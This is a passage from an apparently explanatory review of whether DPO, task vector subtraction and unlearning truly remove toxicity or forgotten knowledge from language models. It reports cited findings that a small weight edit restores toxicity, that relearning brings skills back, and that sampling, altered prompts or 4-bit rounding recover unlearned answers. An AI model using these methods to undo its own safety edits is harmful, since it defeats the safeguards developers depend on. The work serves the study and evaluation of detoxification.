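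Such a reference model is difficult to build for toxicity. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimated which training documents contributed most to a small model's toxicity, removed them and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%. Their own method penalizes a model throughout training for predicting the 2% of tokens most responsible for toxicity. It reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten, and they report that the resulting models contain no toxic directions in their activations. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a model lacks the capacity for toxicity. Still, a model trained to avoid certain tokens has learned something about them, so it isn't quite the same as a model never trained on abusive text.

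*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) argues that detoxification should suppress toxic output without erasing a model's knowledge of toxic language. In its experiment, a version of Google's Gemma model was steered away from toxic words through changes to its activations. The model could still explain where a swear word came from and why slurs are harmful, though it censored or altered some of the words.

### What DPO leaves in the weights

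*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO training. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic text from the model's activations. They then identified the 128 value vectors, which the feed-forward units add to the activations, that were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely.

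DPO lowered the average toxicity score on challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3. But it barely changed the weights. Every set Lee and colleagues compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

The model had instead learned to avoid activating the toxic units. A unit becomes active when the dot product of its key vector k and the incoming activations x is positive. If k·x = 0.5 for some prompt, and training shifts x by δ with k·δ = −0.8, the dot product falls to −0.3. The unit becomes almost inactive, although its value vector is unchanged.

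The shift δ comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors there moved in the direction opposite to δ, but they still contribute to it because GPT-2's inactive units have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign. For example, if 1,000 value vectors each move by 0.01 against δ and their units have an activation of −0.05, together they add 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 in the direction of δ.

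Lee and colleagues then showed that a small edit to a few of the weights could restore the toxicity. It raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above its original level, without worsening perplexity. DPO had therefore made GPT-2 Medium produce toxic output less often on the test prompts without removing its capacity to do so.

Their account of the mechanism needs a correction, which Lee helped to make. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. They took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic units to the average values those units have after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that DPO does not work mainly by silencing these units.

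The rest of the effect is spread over all the feed-forward units. After DPO, slightly more than half of them wrote less in the toxic direction and the others wrote more, which left a small net reduction in each layer. The value vectors again kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals. So DPO hardly changes the weights in any of the four models, but its effect involves much more than avoiding a few toxic units.

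### Whether subtraction does the same

Zhang and colleagues' LoRA adapter changed only attention, so subtracting it left every value vector that promoted swear words in GPT-2 Large unchanged. Ethos also edits only attention, so it leaves such vectors unchanged too.

For full fine-tuning, it is less certain whether subtracting a toxic vector removes toxicity or suppresses it. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO changes the weights so little because it discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen copy. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments has no such constraint. They cite earlier work on artificial tasks in which fine-tuning made concentrated changes in the late layers. A toxic vector could therefore include large changes to a few toxic value vectors, and subtracting it might reverse them, though the low learning rate in the GPT-2 experiments makes very large changes unlikely. Comparing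 the value vectors before and after subtraction would settle this, and anyone who has the toxic vector could do it without new training.

Unchanged value vectors do not prove that the model's full capacity for toxicity remains. Duan and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium can write abuse even without its most toxic value vectors, so some of the capacity must lie elsewhere. A relearning test would give better evidence by comparing how quickly the edited model and a model that never had the behaviour learn it. None of the subtraction studies on toxicity included such a test.

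### A relearning test on robot skills

The closest test is *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, an August 2026 audit of task vector subtraction in robot control. Wang and colleagues edited a model with about 1.4 billion weights that had learned ten skills in a simulated kitchen. They derived each task vector from an expert model trained on one skill, and gave each edited model 20 attempts at every skill.

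The five skills that subtraction could suppress selectively stayed suppressed from new starting positions. The drawer skill also stayed suppressed when Wang and colleagues reworded the instruction in three ways. With these wordings, the unedited model succeeded in 80–95% of attempts and the edited model in none. This is some evidence that the edited model rarely performs the skill even beyond the exact test prompts, although nobody searched for a wording that would bring it back.

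Wang and colleagues then trained the edited model on the drawer skill again, alongside a base model that had never learned it. After 250 steps, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and the base model in none. After 500 steps, the edited model succeeded in 19 and the base model in all 20. They conclude that the result is consistent with masking, in which the skill stays in the weights but the model doesn't use it.

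This result is suggestive, but the edited model had already been trained on the other nine skills in the same kitchen, while the base model apparently had not. Some of the edited model's advantage may come from having already learned to move the arm and process the camera images. A better reference would be a model trained only on the other nine skills, which Wang and colleagues built for a different comparison. The test also covers only one skill and one training run.

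If toxic vectors behave similarly, a detoxified model could become toxic again after a little further training, perhaps even on text that isn't abusive. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, such as learning another language, can change its toxicity rate in ways that are hard to predict. Developers who fine-tune a detoxified model should therefore measure its toxicity again.

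### Damage that appears only when the model acts

The edits suppressed the targeted skills much more reliably than they preserved the robot's other skills, and four of the five edits reduced the success rate of at least one other skill to zero. Subtracting the drawer skill lowered the other skills' success rate from 93% to 74% of attempts. Much of that loss was avoidable, since the rate was 96% in the model retrained without the drawer skill.

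Removing several skills at once did more damage to the remaining skills. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two vectors, lowering λ to keep the total change about the same size, the remaining skills succeeded in only 10% of attempts. With three or more vectors, the robot could not perform any skill. A developer who wants to subtract separate vectors for threats, slurs and sexual insults should therefore test the combined edit, even if each vector works alone.

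A robot acts in a closed loop, meaning each movement changes what its camera sees next. If an edit makes the gripper stop a centimetre short, the next image may show a scene absent from the training demonstrations, and the following movement is likely to be worse. The loss does not measure this problem because it scores each predicted movement against a recorded demonstration in which all the earlier movements were correct.

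Wang and colleagues found a case in which the edit that raised the loss less did more harm to another of the robot's skills. Subtracting the drawer vector raised the loss by 0.09, and the robot still succeeded at the other skill in 90% of attempts. Adding the drawer vector and a second vector raised the loss by only 0.05, but the success rate at that skill fell to zero.

A language model chooses each word based on the words it has already written, so an early mistake can lead to more. Reference perplexity doesn't measure this effect because it always supplies the correct earlier words. Many toxicity tests also stop after about 20 tokens. Longer tests would be needed to find out whether a model that is polite for one sentence becomes abusive over a long conversation.

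### Forgotten facts and indirect questions

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for hidden capacity in another way, by asking for the same information indirectly. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, they made three language models forget facts about the real world and the Harry Potter books, using six methods, including task vector subtraction. They measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost, so 100% means complete forgetting. The table gives their results for subtraction.

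| Type of question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 59.0% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Chain of two facts | 63.5% | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| General rule applied to a case | 52.7% | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Property shared by two things | 69.4% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| Same thing under another name | 39.8% | 39.4% | 57.7% |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 27.6% | 40.6% | 52.1% |
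| Elimination of alternatives | 34.9% | 25.8% | 31.6% |

Subtraction worked about as well on questions that require chaining facts together as on direct questions, but much worse on questions that can be answered by elimination. Some of that gap may come from guessing rather than hidden knowledge, because ruling out alternatives makes the answer easier to guess. Questions that use another name for the same thing are better evidence because they reveal less about the answer. Subtraction removed only about 40% of the two smaller models' accuracy on these questions.

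Qian and colleagues also tried three ways of recovering the answers to questions that each model had apparently forgotten. None of the three methods involved further training, so the benchmark doesn't show how quickly subtracted knowledge would return if someone retrained the model. The table gives the share of answers recovered after subtraction, first for direct questions and then for indirect ones.

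| Recovery test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sampled answers instead of the single most likely one | 32.6%, 44.0% | 15.9%, 22.2% | 32.5%, 37.2% |
| Altered prompt | 12.9%, 16.6% | 16.9%, 31.2% | 29.9%, 37.9% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 39.0%, 47.1% | 66.4%, 67.3% | 56.8%, 56.0% |

Rounding recovered the most, which is worrying because people often round a model's weights simply to save memory. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns both an original weight of 0.52 and an edited weight of 0.54 into 0.5, which erases the edit. An edited weight of 0.56 would become 0.6, so rounding can undo an edit in some weights and exaggerate it in others.

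These results apply only partly to toxicity. A model either gives the right answer to a factual question or doesn't, whereas toxicity is a tendency across many possible texts. Qian and colleagues state that their study excludes implicit harmful behaviour. The sampling result also adds little, because toxicity experiments already draw many samples. The rounding result is more relevant, because it depends on the size of the weight changes and not on what the model has forgotten. It would be easy to check by rounding a detoxified model's weights and measuring its toxicity again.

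Forgetting is sometimes more durable, at least for facts and with other methods. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of the five topics it had forgotten. After 1,000 steps, the model correctly answered 9 of 60 questions about the other three. When the retraining covered 10 of the 20 questions on a single topic, the model correctly answered one of the other 10. A similar test could measure whether retraining a detoxified model on one kind of abuse also brings back other kinds.

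### Toxicity without offensive words

A model can also stop swearing and remain hostile through implicit toxicity, which is abuse without openly abusive words. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* describes how it works through euphemism, sarcasm and metaphor, and often depends on what the reader already knows. One example is a polite claim that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education.

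Classifiers often miss implicit toxicity. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) found that they did well on existing collections of implicit abuse, including ToxiGen, but missed 58–97% of new examples written by a language model. Perspective had the highest miss rate.

Subtraction is probably better at removing open abuse than implicit abuse because of how researchers select the training comments. The GPT-2 experiments used only comments that nearly all raters had called toxic. Raters agree most easily about slurs and threats, and they had to judge comments without context, so sarcastic insults would often have fallen below the cut-off. The toxic vector may therefore contain little about implicit abuse. The weak effect of plain subtraction on ToxiGen fits this explanation, though the choice of toxic vector may also have mattered.

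Together, these two problems can make an edit look much better than it is. Suppose a model writes four openly toxic and four implicitly toxic texts in every 100, and the classifier catches 90% of the open ones and 10% of the implicit ones. The measured toxicity rate is 4%. If an edit removes nine-tenths of the openly toxic texts and none of the implicitly toxic ones, the measured rate falls fivefold, to 0.76%, but the true rate falls only from 8% to 4.4%.

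The same problem affects Surana and colleagues' test of DExperts on ToxiGen prompts. They found that 98.5% of continuations were safe, compared with 100% on ordinary prompts, and call the difference a robustness gap. But they scored both sets with Perspective, so the true gap could be much larger. To measure it, people would have to read a sample of the texts that Perspective rated safe.
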